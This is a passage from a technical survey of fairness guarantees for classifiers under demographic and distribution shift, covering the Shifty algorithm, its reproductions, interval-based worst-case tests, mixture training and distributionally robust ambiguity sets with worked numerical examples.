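Demographic parity compares two conditional means, so it doesn't fit the form $\mathbb{E}[H \mid \xi] - \tau$. For such constraints, Giguere and colleagues compute a reweighted confidence interval for each mean and divide $\delta$ among the intervals, so that they all contain their means with probability at least $1-\delta$. They then compute the largest value of $g$ consistent with the intervals. For example, if the approval rate is between 0.50 and 0.56 for men and between 0.31 and 0.37 for women, the gap is at most 0.25.

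The resulting bound is valid but often loose, because it allows every rate to take its worst value at the same time. Giguere gives an extreme example, a constraint function equal to $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[-f]$ for some quantity $f$. This is always zero, but if the method is given only the range 0 to 1 for each term, it returns a bound of 2. A looser bound makes "no solution found" more common but doesn't raise the failure rate.

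### Experiments with simulated shifts

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty-ttest on two data sets. The first was the Adult census data, which describe 48,842 people, of whom they used only those recorded as black or white. The classifiers predicted who was a high earner, with race as the fairness attribute $S$ and sex as the demographic attribute $T$. The second was the 43,303 student records that Thomas and colleagues had used, from the Brazilian university UFRGS. The classifiers again predicted grades from entrance-exam scores, with sex as $S$ and race as $T$.

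They simulated the shifts by resampling. They treated each data set as a complete population, drew training sets from it at random, and then changed the share of each group of $T$ without altering the records inside the groups. This let them calculate the constraint function exactly, before and after the shift. Within-group invariance held by construction, and Shifty received the exact new shares. The design is a fair way to check the algorithm, since any excess failures must come from the algorithm itself, but it provides no evidence about how often real populations change in this way.

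The shift in the UFRGS data was much harder to handle than the one in the Adult data. In the Adult data, the larger sex group grew from 67.6% to 85% of the population. Its members had a weight of 1.26 and everyone else had a weight of 0.46, which leaves an effective sample size of about 88% of the records. In the UFRGS data, one racial group grew from 0.6% to 30%, so each of its members had a weight of about 50. For a constraint without conditioning, the effective sample size would be about 6% of the records. In a safety set of 10,000 students, about 60 would represent 30% of the new population.

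The experiments covered five constraints, each comparing the two groups of $S$:

| Constraint | What it limits | Adult | UFRGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap in selection rates | at most 0.05 | at most 0.10 |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher | at least 0.80 | at least 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in false-positive rates | at most 0.15 | at most 0.05 |
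| Predictive equality | Gap in false-negative rates | at most 0.025 | at most 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | Sum of the last two gaps | at most 0.20 | at most 0.10 |

(The names are those of Giguere and colleagues. Other authors usually define equal opportunity by true-positive rates and predictive equality by false-positive rates.)

The experiments used $\delta = 0.05$ and 25 trials for each setting, with training sets of several sizes. The comparison included the standard Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, and RFLearn. RFLearn promotes fairness under covariate shift without deployment data, but it offers no guarantee.

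On the Adult data, Shifty-ttest's failure rate after the shift stayed below 5% for both demographic parity and disparate impact. The standard Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates within the limit before the shift but often violated the constraint after it, as the theory predicts. Fairness Constraints and RFLearn failed 100% of the time on both constraints, before and after the shift, and Fairlearn failed 100% of the time on disparate impact.

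Some of these comparisons are less damning than they look. Fairlearn was not designed for disparate impact, and Fairness Constraints was not designed for either constraint. Giguere and colleagues included them for illustration. The failure rate also counts every violation equally, whatever its size. For RFLearn, the constraint function averaged 0.0175 after the shift, so with a tolerance of 0.05 its models had an average gap of about 0.07 in selection rates. A user might accept that gap if they wanted a roughly fair model and did not need to stay under 0.05.

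Twenty-five trials also give only a rough check of a 5% limit. One failure in 25 is a 4% failure rate, and even no failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 11%. The evidence for Shifty is mainly that the same result appeared across two data sets, several constraints and many training set sizes.

The protection seemed to have little downside on the Adult data. Shifty-ttest matched the accuracy of the standard Seldonian algorithms and came close to the most accurate baselines when the training set was large. It needed slightly more data than the standard algorithms before it reliably returned a model. For experiments on the UFRGS data, Giguere's dissertation describes a clearer loss of accuracy and a clearer increase in the data needed. In those experiments, the algorithm did not know the new shares exactly, which is a harder problem that calls for intervals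 of shares.

On the UFRGS data, Shifty-ttest again kept its failure rate within 5% for all five constraints. RFLearn and Fairlearn came close to that limit for four of the constraints but often exceeded it after the shift. But for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality, Shifty-ttest mostly returned "no solution found", which doesn't count as a failure. Its low failure rate on those three constraints therefore shows little more than how often it returned no solution, although every baseline exceeded the 5% limit on them.

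Giguere and colleagues attribute this to limits that were too strict. The weight of about 50 probably also contributed. Shifty-ttest could usually return a model on the Adult data, where the weights were close to 1, even though the limit for predictive equality was twice as strict there.

### What two reproductions found

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments using the original code with small adjustments, which took 80 hours of computing time. Their results were approximately the same, and they concluded that Shifty reliably keeps its fairness guarantee under demographic shift. They couldn't compare exact figures because the original results appear only as charts, and they published their own raw results to make later comparisons easier.

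Buchner and colleagues could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. Shifty and the baselines used different classifiers and optimisation methods, so a difference in accuracy, or the lack of one, can't be attributed to the safety test. Some settings in the code also differed from those in the Shifty paper, and Buchner and colleagues had received no reply from its first author when they published. In their introduction, Giguere and colleagues promise no loss of accuracy given enough data, but in their results section they describe a minor loss.

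Buchner and colleagues also questioned how easily Shifty works with other kinds of model. In principle it can test any classifier, but the original implementation trains its candidates with CMA-ES, a gradient-free optimiser that needs more time, computing power and data than the gradient-based training used for most large models. This is a limit of the implementation, since the proof would be the same for a candidate trained by gradient descent.

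Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, carried out a second reproduction, adding another data set and a different classifier. In their runs, Shifty never returned an unfair model. Its accuracy was about 3% lower than that of the other fairness methods, which they took as support for the weaker claim that the loss is minor. But they did not find enough evidence that larger training sets stop Shifty from returning "no solution found". The fairness result is less impressive if many runs returned no model. A user facing a difficult shift also can't assume that collecting more of the old data will produce one.

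## Covering a whole range of possible group shares

Few users know their future group shares exactly. A bank about to expand may be confident only that rural applicants will make up between half and four fifths of the total. Giguere and colleagues gave Shifty a second mode for such users. The user supplies an interval for each new share, and the safety test searches those intervals for the worst case.

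### One test over many possible populations

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of allowed shares, meaning every list $q$ of group shares that sums to one and keeps each share inside its interval. For any single $q$ in this set, the user can compute the weights $\varphi$ as if $q$ were known, and get an upper bound $U(q)$ on the constraint function $g_q(\theta_c)$ in a population with those shares. The algorithm releases the candidate model only if

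$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{I}} U(q) \le 0 .$$

This seems to call for a multiple-testing correction, since the algorithm computes a great many bounds from one data set and each can fail with probability $\delta$. But the true future shares $q^*$ are one fixed point in $\mathcal{I}$, and the maximum is at least as large as the bound at that point. If the candidate violates the constraint at $q^*$, then

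$$\Pr\Big(\max_{q \in \mathcal{I}} U(q) \le 0\Big) \le \Pr\big(U(q^*) \le 0\big) \le \delta .$$

Checking a second bound on the same candidate can only add a reason to reject it, so it doesn't raise the chance of passing a bad model the way testing a second candidate would.

The guarantee also holds if the shares keep changing within their intervals after deployment, or if an opponent who has seen the model chooses them from those intervals, as long as within-group invariance holds. For a given candidate, the allowed shares at which $g_q$ is largest depend on the candidate and the population but not on the safety data, so they too are fixed. A model that violates the constraint *anywhere* in $\mathcal{I}$ therefore passes with probability at most $\delta$.

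The guarantee applies only if the interval contains the true share. If the bank surveys the new district and uses a 99% confidence interval for the rural share, the upper bound on the total failure probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 0.01$.

### What an interval costs

Return to the model that makes errors on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, with a limit of 0.20 on the overall error rate. Group B is 30% of the old population, and the user expects its share to end up between 20% and 45%. The error rate is highest when B's share is highest:

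$$0.10 + 0.20 \cdot 0.45 = 0.19 .$$

So the model is acceptable everywhere in the interval. Whether it passes depends on how much safety data the user has.

For a share $q$ of group B, the weights are $(1-q)/0.7$ for A and $q/0.3$ for B, and the variance of one weighted record is

$$\sigma^2(q) = \frac{(1-q)^2}{0.7}\cdot 0.10 + \frac{q^2}{0.3}\cdot 0.30 - (0.10 + 0.20\,q)^2 .$$

Both the error rate and this variance increase with $q$ between 0.20 and 0.45, so the largest bound is the one at 0.45. There $\sigma^2 = 0.0432 + 0.2025 - 0.0361 = 0.2096$ and $\sigma = 0.458$. Suppose the sample statistics equal their population values. A one-sided 95% normal bound passes if its margin fits between 0.19 and 0.20:

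$$1.645 \cdot \frac{0.458}{\sqrt{n}} \le 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \left(\frac{1.645 \cdot 0.458}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}700 .$$

If the user knew that the shares would not change, the error rate would be 0.16, the standard deviation $\sqrt{0.16 \cdot 0.84} = 0.367$, and the available margin 0.04, so about 230 people would be enough.

The interval multiplies the data requirement by 25. Unequal weights account for a factor of only 1.6. The other factor of 16 comes from the margin, which is four times narrower. The cost therefore depends mostly on how close the worst allowed population comes to the limit, and it climbs steeply at the end:

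| Upper end of B's interval | Worst true error rate | Safety records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 230 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 1,200 |
| 45% | 0.19 | 5,700 |
| 48% | 0.196 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 0.20 | no number is enough |

If a user rounds the upper end of the interval from 45% up to 50% as a precaution, this model cannot be certified. The lower end doesn't affect the result, because group B has the higher error rate.

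These counts are also optimistic. Estimates from real samples vary around the population values, so with 5,700 records the model would pass only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need about 13,000 records.

### Finding the worst shares

In the example it was enough to check the ends of the interval. That works for any limit on a single rate, with any number of groups. The weighted mean is linear in the shares and its standard deviation is convex, so the bound cannot have its only maximum in the interior of $\mathcal{I}$. The user can evaluate it at the corners, where every share but one sits at an end of its interval, and take the largest value. (Conditioning on an event $\xi$ adds a denominator that is also linear in the shares, and the maximum is still at a corner.)

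For a gap between two rates, checking only the ends of the range of group shares can miss a much larger gap in between. Suppose a lender approves 60% of urban and 30% of rural applicants, regardless of sex, and that men are 80% of urban applicants and 20% of rural ones. If nearly all applicants are urban or nearly all are rural, men and women mostly face the same approval rate. With a rural share of 10% or 90%, the gap between the sexes is 0.08. With a rural share of 50%, it is 0.18, because most men are then urban and most women rural. Given enough data, a test that checked only the 10% and 90% shares against a tolerance of 0.15 would pass this model.

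Shifty therefore searches for the maximum numerically, using simplicial homology global optimisation, a general-purpose method from Endres, Sandrock and Focke that needs no derivatives. The documentation for the shgo software cites a proof that the method converges to the global optimum, even for functions with jumps, if the user keeps the default sampling method. But it converges only as the sampled points fill the whole set, so a run that stops after finitely many points can return a value below the true maximum.

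A poor search for the candidate model reduces accuracy somewhat, but a poor search for the worst shares makes the bound too low, so a model that should have failed can be released. The failure probability $\delta$ does not account for this error. With only one or two free shares, a user could avoid it by evaluating the bound on a fine grid and adding the largest amount it could rise between neighbouring points. With many groups, the grid soon becomes too large.

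### Shifty when the shares are unknown

In the dissertation, Giguere tested this mode on the Brazilian student records, using antagonistic deployment shares, which are chosen to disadvantage the model. Shifty kept its guarantee after the shift for all five fairness definitions, and the standard Seldonian algorithms did not.

Adversarial shares are the right test for Shifty, because many borderline models would look safe at shares picked at random from the intervals. The test is harsher on the standard algorithms than practice would be, because their failure rates after the shift are for the worst population in the set, and a user may face a milder one.

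The loss of accuracy and the need for extra data varied with the constraint. Both were clear for disparate impact, but for demographic parity the version based on the $t$-test needed about as much data as a standard Seldonian algorithm. Buchner and colleagues repeated the unknown-shift experiments on the student and Adult data, and the results again supported the fairness guarantee.

Taturyan and colleagues later ran Shifty in this mode on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. They tried ten tolerances between 0.005 and 0.15, with ten runs at each. At some tolerances, half of the runs returned "no solution found" instead of a model. Shifty was also slow on Adult, where the median fit for demographic parity took about three minutes, compared with ten seconds for their own method.

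### Training a model whose overall rate stays flat

Taturyan and colleagues train a model so that its overall selection rate, $R(q) = r_0 + q\,(r_1 - r_0)$, stays near a chosen level $c$ over a range of group shares $q$. The constraint compares the same groups whose shares change, so $S$ and $T$ coincide.

They treat the future share as random, drawn from a distribution such as the uniform one between 10% and 90%, and limit the mean squared distance from the target:

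$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(R(q) - c)^2\big] = (r_1 - r_0)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q) + \big(\mathbb{E}_q[R(q)] - c\big)^2 \le \kappa .$$

The first term on the right penalises a gap between the groups, and the second penalises a wrong overall level. A parity constraint controls only the gap. To keep the gap within $\varepsilon$, the user sets $\kappa = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$.

Training has three steps.

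1. Draw $K$ shares from the chosen distribution. For each one, train an ordinary classifier $h_k$ on the same records, reweighted to have that share.
2. Draw $J$ further shares $q_j$. Estimate, again by reweighting, the selection rate $A_{jk}$ that classifier $k$ would have at share $q_j$.
3. Choose mixture weights $\alpha_k$, which are nonnegative and sum to one, by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{k} \alpha_k \hat\ell_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert A\alpha - c\mathbf{1} \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{J\kappa},$$

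where $\hat\ell_k$ is the average loss of classifier $k$ on the data and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The final model is $\sum_k \alpha_k h_k$. Its output lies between 0 and 1, and the theory treats it as the probability of selecting that person.

The third step is a second-order cone program, a convex problem with a linear objective and a limit on the length of a vector. Standard solvers find its global optimum, which avoids the risk in Shifty that the search stops short. The program also has a solution whenever the mixture may include two constant classifiers, one selecting everybody and the other nobody. Mixing them in the right proportion gives a lottery that selects each person with the same probability $c$, so it is perfectly flat but useless as a predictor. When Shifty would return nothing, this method can return a mixture closer to the lottery.

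On Adult under demographic parity, the reweighted classifiers all had similar slopes, none near zero, so a tight budget forced the program to put weight on the constant classifiers, and accuracy collapsed. Taturyan and colleagues fixed this by adding 20 classifiers trained on data with some labels flipped, which gave the program a wider range of slopes to combine.

### How strong the deployment bound is

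With high probability, and for every share in the chosen range at once, the final model satisfies

$$|R(q) - c| \le \big(\sqrt{\kappa} + e_n + \sqrt{e_J}\big)\left(1 + \frac{|q - \bar q|}{\mathrm{sd}(q)}\right),$$

where $\bar q$ and $\mathrm{sd}(q)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the share under the chosen distribution. The error $e_n$ comes from estimating rates on $n$ records and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The term $\sqrt{e_J}$ comes from using $J$ sample shares and shrinks like $J^{-3/4}$, provided that the user spreads these shares evenly over the range. The bound is weakest at the ends, for populations dominated by one group.

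This is a finite-sample statement with explicit constants, so it doesn't rely on normality as Shifty-ttest does. But the constants are large. For a group that makes up 30% of the data, with a range from 10% to 90%, a budget of 0.05, 10,000 records, an overall failure probability of 0.05, and $K = 30$ and $J = 60$ as in the experiments, the bound allows the rate to be 0.30 away from the target in the middle of the range. At the ends it allows 0.83, which rules out nothing if the target is 0.5. With a million records and $J = 10{,}000$, the figure at the ends falls to 0.09. At ordinary sample sizes, the theorem mainly shows that the method converges to the right answer.

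The theorem holds conditionally on the data used to train the $K$ classifiers, so the $n$ records used to estimate their rates must be separate. But the algorithm as printed uses one sample for both steps. A user who wants the bound has to split the data, as is done for a safety test.

### From Adult and COMPAS to eleven states

Taturyan and colleagues compared their mixture with ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn and a post-processing method that adjusts a trained model's outputs. On Adult and COMPAS, they measured the deployment gap, which is the largest distance between the selection rate and the target as one group's share goes from 0 to 100%. For equal opportunity in the usual sense (equal true-positive rates), they used the overall true-positive rate instead of the selection rate. The mixture had the smallest deployment gap in every setting, by a large margin.

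This is close to what the method optimises, and the competing methods were not given the target level as a goal. The comparison of accuracy and fairness was more mixed. The mixture beat Fairlearn and post-processing on COMPAS. On Adult, all methods were within 0.005 of each other in accuracy under equal opportunity, but the mixture lost more accuracy than the others under demographic parity when the budget was tight. Accuracy was highest when the target $c$ was near the ordinary model's selection rate, and it dropped to that of a constant classifier for extreme targets.

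On both data sets they simulated the shift by reweighting test records, which makes within-group invariance true by construction. The test that took models from California to 11 other states is more informative. The training data were 80,000 Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey, and between 68% and 95% of residents in the other states were White. The parity budget was 0.01, and the results are averages over five runs:

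| Method | Accuracy | Mean parity gap | Largest distance from target in any state | Slope of selection rate against White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Mixture | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Fairlearn | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Post-processing | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.042 |

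The mixture stayed closest to its target, within 1.5 percentage points in the worst state, and was also the most accurate. It benefited from a modest use of deployment-like data, because Taturyan and colleagues chose its range of shares by looking at deployment gaps in three additional states. A user with data from only one state could not do this.

The last column is evidence against within-group invariance. If only the racial mix differed between states, each model's parity gap would be the same everywhere and would equal the slope of its selection rate. The slope is more than five times the gap for post-processing and a third of the gap for ordinary logistic regression, so the unconstrained model had a flatter rate across real states than the mixture trained to be flat. The invariance probably fails partly because "not White" describes quite different people in different states.

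The other warning is the mixture's parity gap, which was limited to 0.01 during training in California but averaged 0.052 elsewhere. Changes in racial shares alone can't change this gap, so most of the increase must come from differences within the groups.

Shifty was the only method whose average gap in the other states stayed within the budget. But its selection rate was 40 points from the target in the worst state, and it lost a lot of accuracy. On COMPAS its accuracy was close to 0.5. A model that treats nearly everyone alike satisfies parity at almost any selection rate, and Shifty's constraint doesn't specify one, so the distance from the target measures something the method wasn't designed to control.

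The averages for Shifty also leave out the runs that returned no solution. Only one run out of 60 did so in the census experiment, but up to half did at some settings on Adult and COMPAS. On those two data sets, the simulated shifts changed only the shares of the groups under comparison, which cannot break the constraint for a fixed model. These experiments therefore do not measure the benefit of Shifty's protection against shifts in some other attribute.

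### A flat rate and a passed test

The cone program compares an *estimated* distance with a threshold, without a confidence margin, and then returns a model. It has no safety test and cannot return "no solution found", and the user cannot set a $\delta$ for the claim that the parity gap is below a chosen tolerance. A selection rate that stays nearly flat as the group share changes does imply a small gap. If the rate is within 0.02 of the target at group shares of both 10% and 90%, the gap can be at most $0.04/0.8 = 0.05$. But the method gives no usable guarantee, at ordinary sample sizes, that the rate is that flat. It also doesn't cover a gap that changes because a different attribute shifts, as when the share of men changes and the constraint compares races.

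*Stability* is a broader idea than this algorithm, and *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) already applies it to recommender systems, where the constraint compares how useful the recommendations are. For high-confidence constraints, its most promising use may be in choosing the candidate model, because a wide interval affects a flat candidate much less when Shifty tests it. An overall error rate, like a selection rate, is linear in the mixture weights, so the same program could flatten it. Suppose it produced a model with a 16% error rate in both groups, which matches the running example's current overall rate. With B's share anywhere between 20% and 45%, the worst-case test would need about 260 safety records to release that model, instead of 5,700.

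## Covering unknown shifts with a set of distributions

An interval of group shares protects the bank only while people within each group stay the same. If rural applicants' credit histories also become shorter, or a recession changes who repays, no such interval covers the new population. A user who can't tell which part of the distribution will change can require the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set around the old one.

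This is the approach of distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey in a work of that name. They trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set is called the ambiguity set. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the set, a model $\theta$ is acceptable when

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} g_Q(\theta) \le 0 .$$

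To certify a model, the user chooses $\mathcal{U}$, computes the largest value of $g$ over it, and adds a margin for sampling error. This gives Property B if the deployment distribution is in $\mathcal{U}$.

### Divergence balls, subpopulations and Wasserstein balls

Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets included implausible distributions that the data could have ruled out, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. Most recent work instead uses a neighbourhood of the observed distribution.

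A *divergence ball* limits how much the probabilities change. Let $L = dQ/dP$ be the importance weight. The chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)^2\big] \le \rho ,$$

so $\rho$ is a limit on the variance of the weights. It is closely related to the effective sample size, since weights with variance $\rho$ reduce $n$ records to about $n/(1+\rho)$. Other balls use relative entropy, Hellinger distance or total variation distance in place of this variance.

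The *subpopulation* set contains every group that makes up at least a fraction $\nu$ of the population, whether or not anyone has a name for it. This is the same as requiring $L \le 1/\nu$. The largest mean of a quantity $H$ over the set has a dual form, a minimisation over one number in place of a search over distributions:

$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \inf_{u}\Big\{ u + \tfrac{1}{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(H-u,\,0)\big] \Big\} .$$

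In finance the right-hand side is called conditional value at risk.

A *Wasserstein ball* limits how far people's features move. Its radius $r$ is a budget for transport, such as the root-mean-square distance between each person's old and new features, and the user has to decide how to measure that distance. With a cost $c(z,z')$ for turning person $z$ into person $z'$, the dual is

$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ \lambda r^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z'} \big(H(z') - \lambda\, c(z,z')^2\big)\Big] \Big\} .$$

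Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of squared distance, and each person moves to the point where the increase in $H$ minus the penalty is largest.

The sets differ in whether they allow people unlike any in the old population. Chi-square balls, relative-entropy balls and subpopulations don't, because they only reweight types that already occur. Wasserstein balls allow new types whose features are close to those of existing people. Hellinger and total variation balls allow any new types, as long as they make up a small enough part of the population.

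### The worst mean in a chi-square ball

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $H$ under $P$. The weights average to one, so $L-1$ has mean zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] - \mu = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)(H-\mu)\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(H-\mu)^2]} \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma .$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The mean of $H$ can therefore never exceed $\mu + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$ anywhere in the ball.

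Equality requires weights that rise in a straight line with $H$:

$$L = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{H-\mu}{\sigma} .$$

A weight can't be negative, so these weights describe a real distribution only if $L \ge 0$ at the smallest value of $H$, which means

$$\rho \le \frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu - H_{\min})^2} .$$

The formula is exact up to this radius. For an error rate, the condition becomes $\rho \le (1-\mu)/\mu$. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, proves the result for finite sets of outcomes and also solves for larger radii. De Bock works with the smallest mean, so the signs are reversed. At larger radii, the worst distribution gives no weight to the people with the lowest $H$, and a similar formula applies to those who remain. The simple formula still gives a valid upper bound there, but it is higher than the true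 worst case.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst mean also rises in proportion to the standard deviation for other smooth divergences when the radius is small. It defines the chi-square divergence with a factor of ½, which turns $\sqrt{\rho}$ into $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so a radius copied from one work to another can be wrong by a factor of two.

### What knowing the structure of the shift is worth

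Return to the model that makes errors on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, with a limit of 0.20. Group B grows from 30% to 60% of the population, and the overall error rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22. The chi-square size of this shift is

$$\rho = \frac{(0.4-0.7)^2}{0.7} + \frac{(0.6-0.3)^2}{0.3} = 0.429 .$$

A user who knows only that the shift is no larger than this has to allow for an error rate of

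$$0.16 + \sqrt{0.429}\cdot\sqrt{0.16 \cdot 0.84} = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 .$$

The figure is exact, since the threshold for this model is $0.84/0.16 = 5.25$. Some distribution in the ball has an error rate of 0.40, but it does not resemble the actual shift. In that distribution, group B's share rises only to 37.5%, while the error rate climbs from 10% to 28% in group A and from 30% to 60% in group B.

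Other sets can be made just large enough to contain the same shift:

| What the user assumes | Size of the set | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only group shares change | B at most 60% | 0.22 |
| Any subpopulation | at least half the people | 0.32 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.429 | 0.40 |
| Relative-entropy ball | 0.192 | 0.42 |
| Hellinger ball | 0.216 | 0.43 |
| Total variation ball | 0.30 | 0.46 |

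Errors affect 16% of the population, and the worst half contains all of them, so the subpopulation figure is $0.16/0.5 = 0.32$. This is pessimistic in practice because no recorded attribute identifies exactly the people on whom a model will make errors.

The difference between 0.40 and 0.22 comes from the variance used in the formula. Under within-group invariance, only each group's average error rate matters, so the formula uses only the variance between groups, which is $0.3 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.2^2 = 0.0084$ out of a total of 0.1344. Its square root is a quarter of the full standard deviation, so the possible increase falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Most of the variation in errors is within groups, and an unstructured ball lets the population shift along that variation too.

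The gap affects how accurate a model must be before the user can release it. With unlimited data and a limit of 0.20, the chi-square ball requires a current error rate of at most 5.3%, and the subpopulation set requires at most 10%. If only the group shares change, 15% is enough, as long as the reduction from today's 16% comes from group B.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for the future

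All of these figures treat $P$ as known. With a finite sample, the user can first compute an upper confidence bound on the mean and then put that bound into the worst-case formula. For 1,000 safety records that match the example's rates, the 95% bound on the current error rate is 0.179. The subpopulation bound becomes $0.179/0.5 = 0.36$, and the chi-square bound becomes 0.43. The chance of failure is still at most $\delta$, because a single confidence bound is the only random step. (For the chi-square ball this works as long as the bound on the mean is below one half. For quantities with more than two values, the user also needs a bound on the variance, and has to divide $\delta$ between the two.)

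An ambiguity set can also handle the sampling error itself, and much of the statistical theory about radii concerns this use. Draw a chi-square ball around the *sample*, with $\rho = 1.645^2/n$. The worst mean inside it is

$$\hat\mu + 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

which is the ordinary one-sided 95% normal bound. With 1,000 records the radius is 0.0027.

This ball is much smaller than one chosen to cover the whole population distribution. For 95% coverage when the records fall into 40 categories, the usual large-sample rule gives a radius of about 0.055, which is 20 times as large. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) explains the difference by noting that a ball can provide the statistical guarantee even if it rarely or never covers the population distribution. A user who wants to bound only one mean doesn't need to cover the whole distribution.

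Neither radius protects against a future shift. Both shrink towards zero as the user collects more data from the old population, while the size of the shift in the example stays at 0.429. The sampling radius of 0.0027 corresponds to group B growing from 30% to 32.4%, and sampling error already uses up even that protection. So a claim that a model is "robust within a ball chosen at 95% confidence" may mean only that the user has allowed for a finite sample.

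### What evidence could set the shift radius

The old data can't determine the radius for future shifts, so the user needs another source, such as past changes. The bank could measure how far its applicants moved from each year to the next and use the largest change as the radius. If the next change is exchangeable with the past ones, so that each is equally likely to be the largest, then it exceeds the maximum of $k$ past changes with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. Four yearly changes leave a risk of up to 20%, and the bank would need 19 to reduce it to 5%. This risk is in addition to $\delta$. Exchangeability is also a kind of stationarity assumption, because it requires that the *sizes* of shifts have no trend.

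Measuring past shifts is harder than it sounds. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into 40 common categories and compares two samples of 1,000 from exactly the same population. The estimated chi-square distance between them averages about 0.08, from chance alone. In the running example, the largest radius at which the model still meets its limit is

$$\rho = \left(\frac{0.20-0.16}{0.367}\right)^2 = 0.012 ,$$

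so noise alone would make the model look impossible to certify. Coarser categories reduce the noise but hide changes inside each category.

Expert judgement is another source for the radius, but experts seldom think in units of chi-square divergence. They are more likely to have a view on group shares, default rates or incomes. Converting a view on group shares into a radius discards most of the information in it, as the comparison of 0.22 with 0.40 shows.

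Instead of choosing a radius, the user can also report the largest radius at which the model still meets the limit. For the example this is 0.012, about the size of the shift when group B grows from 30% to 35%. If only the group shares changed, however, the model would meet the limit until B reached 50%. Users can compare models by this break-even radius, but someone still has to judge whether a larger shift is likely.

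### Transfer of fairness under a bounded shift

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a fixed model's fairness gap can grow when the population within each group changes. The bounds take the size of the shift as given.

For demographic parity between two groups, let $\beta_s$ be the model's selection rate in group $s$, and let $B_s$ limit the variance of the importance weights on features within that group. They prove that

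$$\text{gap}_Q \le \text{gap}_P + \sum_s \sqrt{\beta_s(1-\beta_s)\,B_s} .$$

This is the chi-square result applied once in each group, with one group's selection rate rising and the other's falling. Chen and colleagues state it for covariate shift, but the proof uses only the distribution of features, so the result holds even if the relation between features and labels changes.

The bound can be very weak, as in the bank example. The bank's model approves 58% of men and 49% of women, and the rural share of applicants rises from 20% to 70%. If the features reveal where an applicant lives, the weights have a variance of $0.5^2/0.16 = 1.56$ within each sex, and the bound on the gap is $0.09 + 1.25\cdot(0.494+0.500) = 1.33$. This bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1, and the actual new gap is only 0.19. With a tolerance of 0.15, the bound could certify the model only up to a rural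 share of about 22%, although the actual gap stays within the tolerance until the rural share reaches 50%.

Their bound for label shift is much tighter. If the share of positive labels in group $s$ changes by at most $B_s$, then

$$\text{gap}_Q \le \text{gap}_P + \sum_s B_s\,\big|\text{TPR}_s - \text{FPR}_s\big| .$$

The lender approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who wouldn't. If the share who would repay falls from 50% to 30% in one group, the gap grows by exactly the bound, $0.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.12$. If the share falls equally in both groups, the gap stays at zero but the bound is 0.24. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound ignores the direction in which each group moves. They also found that the bound was close to the actual change in a simulation where the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions.

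They compared the bounds with real shifts in about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, covering all 50 US states from 2014 to 2018. The models used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with separate thresholds for women and men. They moved models between states in the same year and, separately, reused a state's 2014 model in 2018. Based on a statistical test, features seemed to change much more than labels between states, while labels seemed to change more over time. They therefore applied the covariate-shift bound to shifts between states and the label-shift bound to shifts over time.

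Over time, the label-shift bound was above the actual change in the parity gap and of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the parity bound was useful only for some choices of thresholds. Chen and colleagues' separate bound for equal opportunity was also above the actual disparity between states, and it was tightest for accurate models. They conclude that the bounds are "not vacuous", even though the real shifts only roughly fitted the assumptions. An analyst can compute the size of a past shift from data on both populations, but a user in 2014 would have had to guess it. The test therefore supports the formulas but doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the right $B_s$ in advance.

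Real shifts can also mix covariate shift and label shift. Chen and colleagues warn that a user can't add the bounds for the two together without knowing something about the distribution in between.

### Certificates from a decomposition into subpopulations

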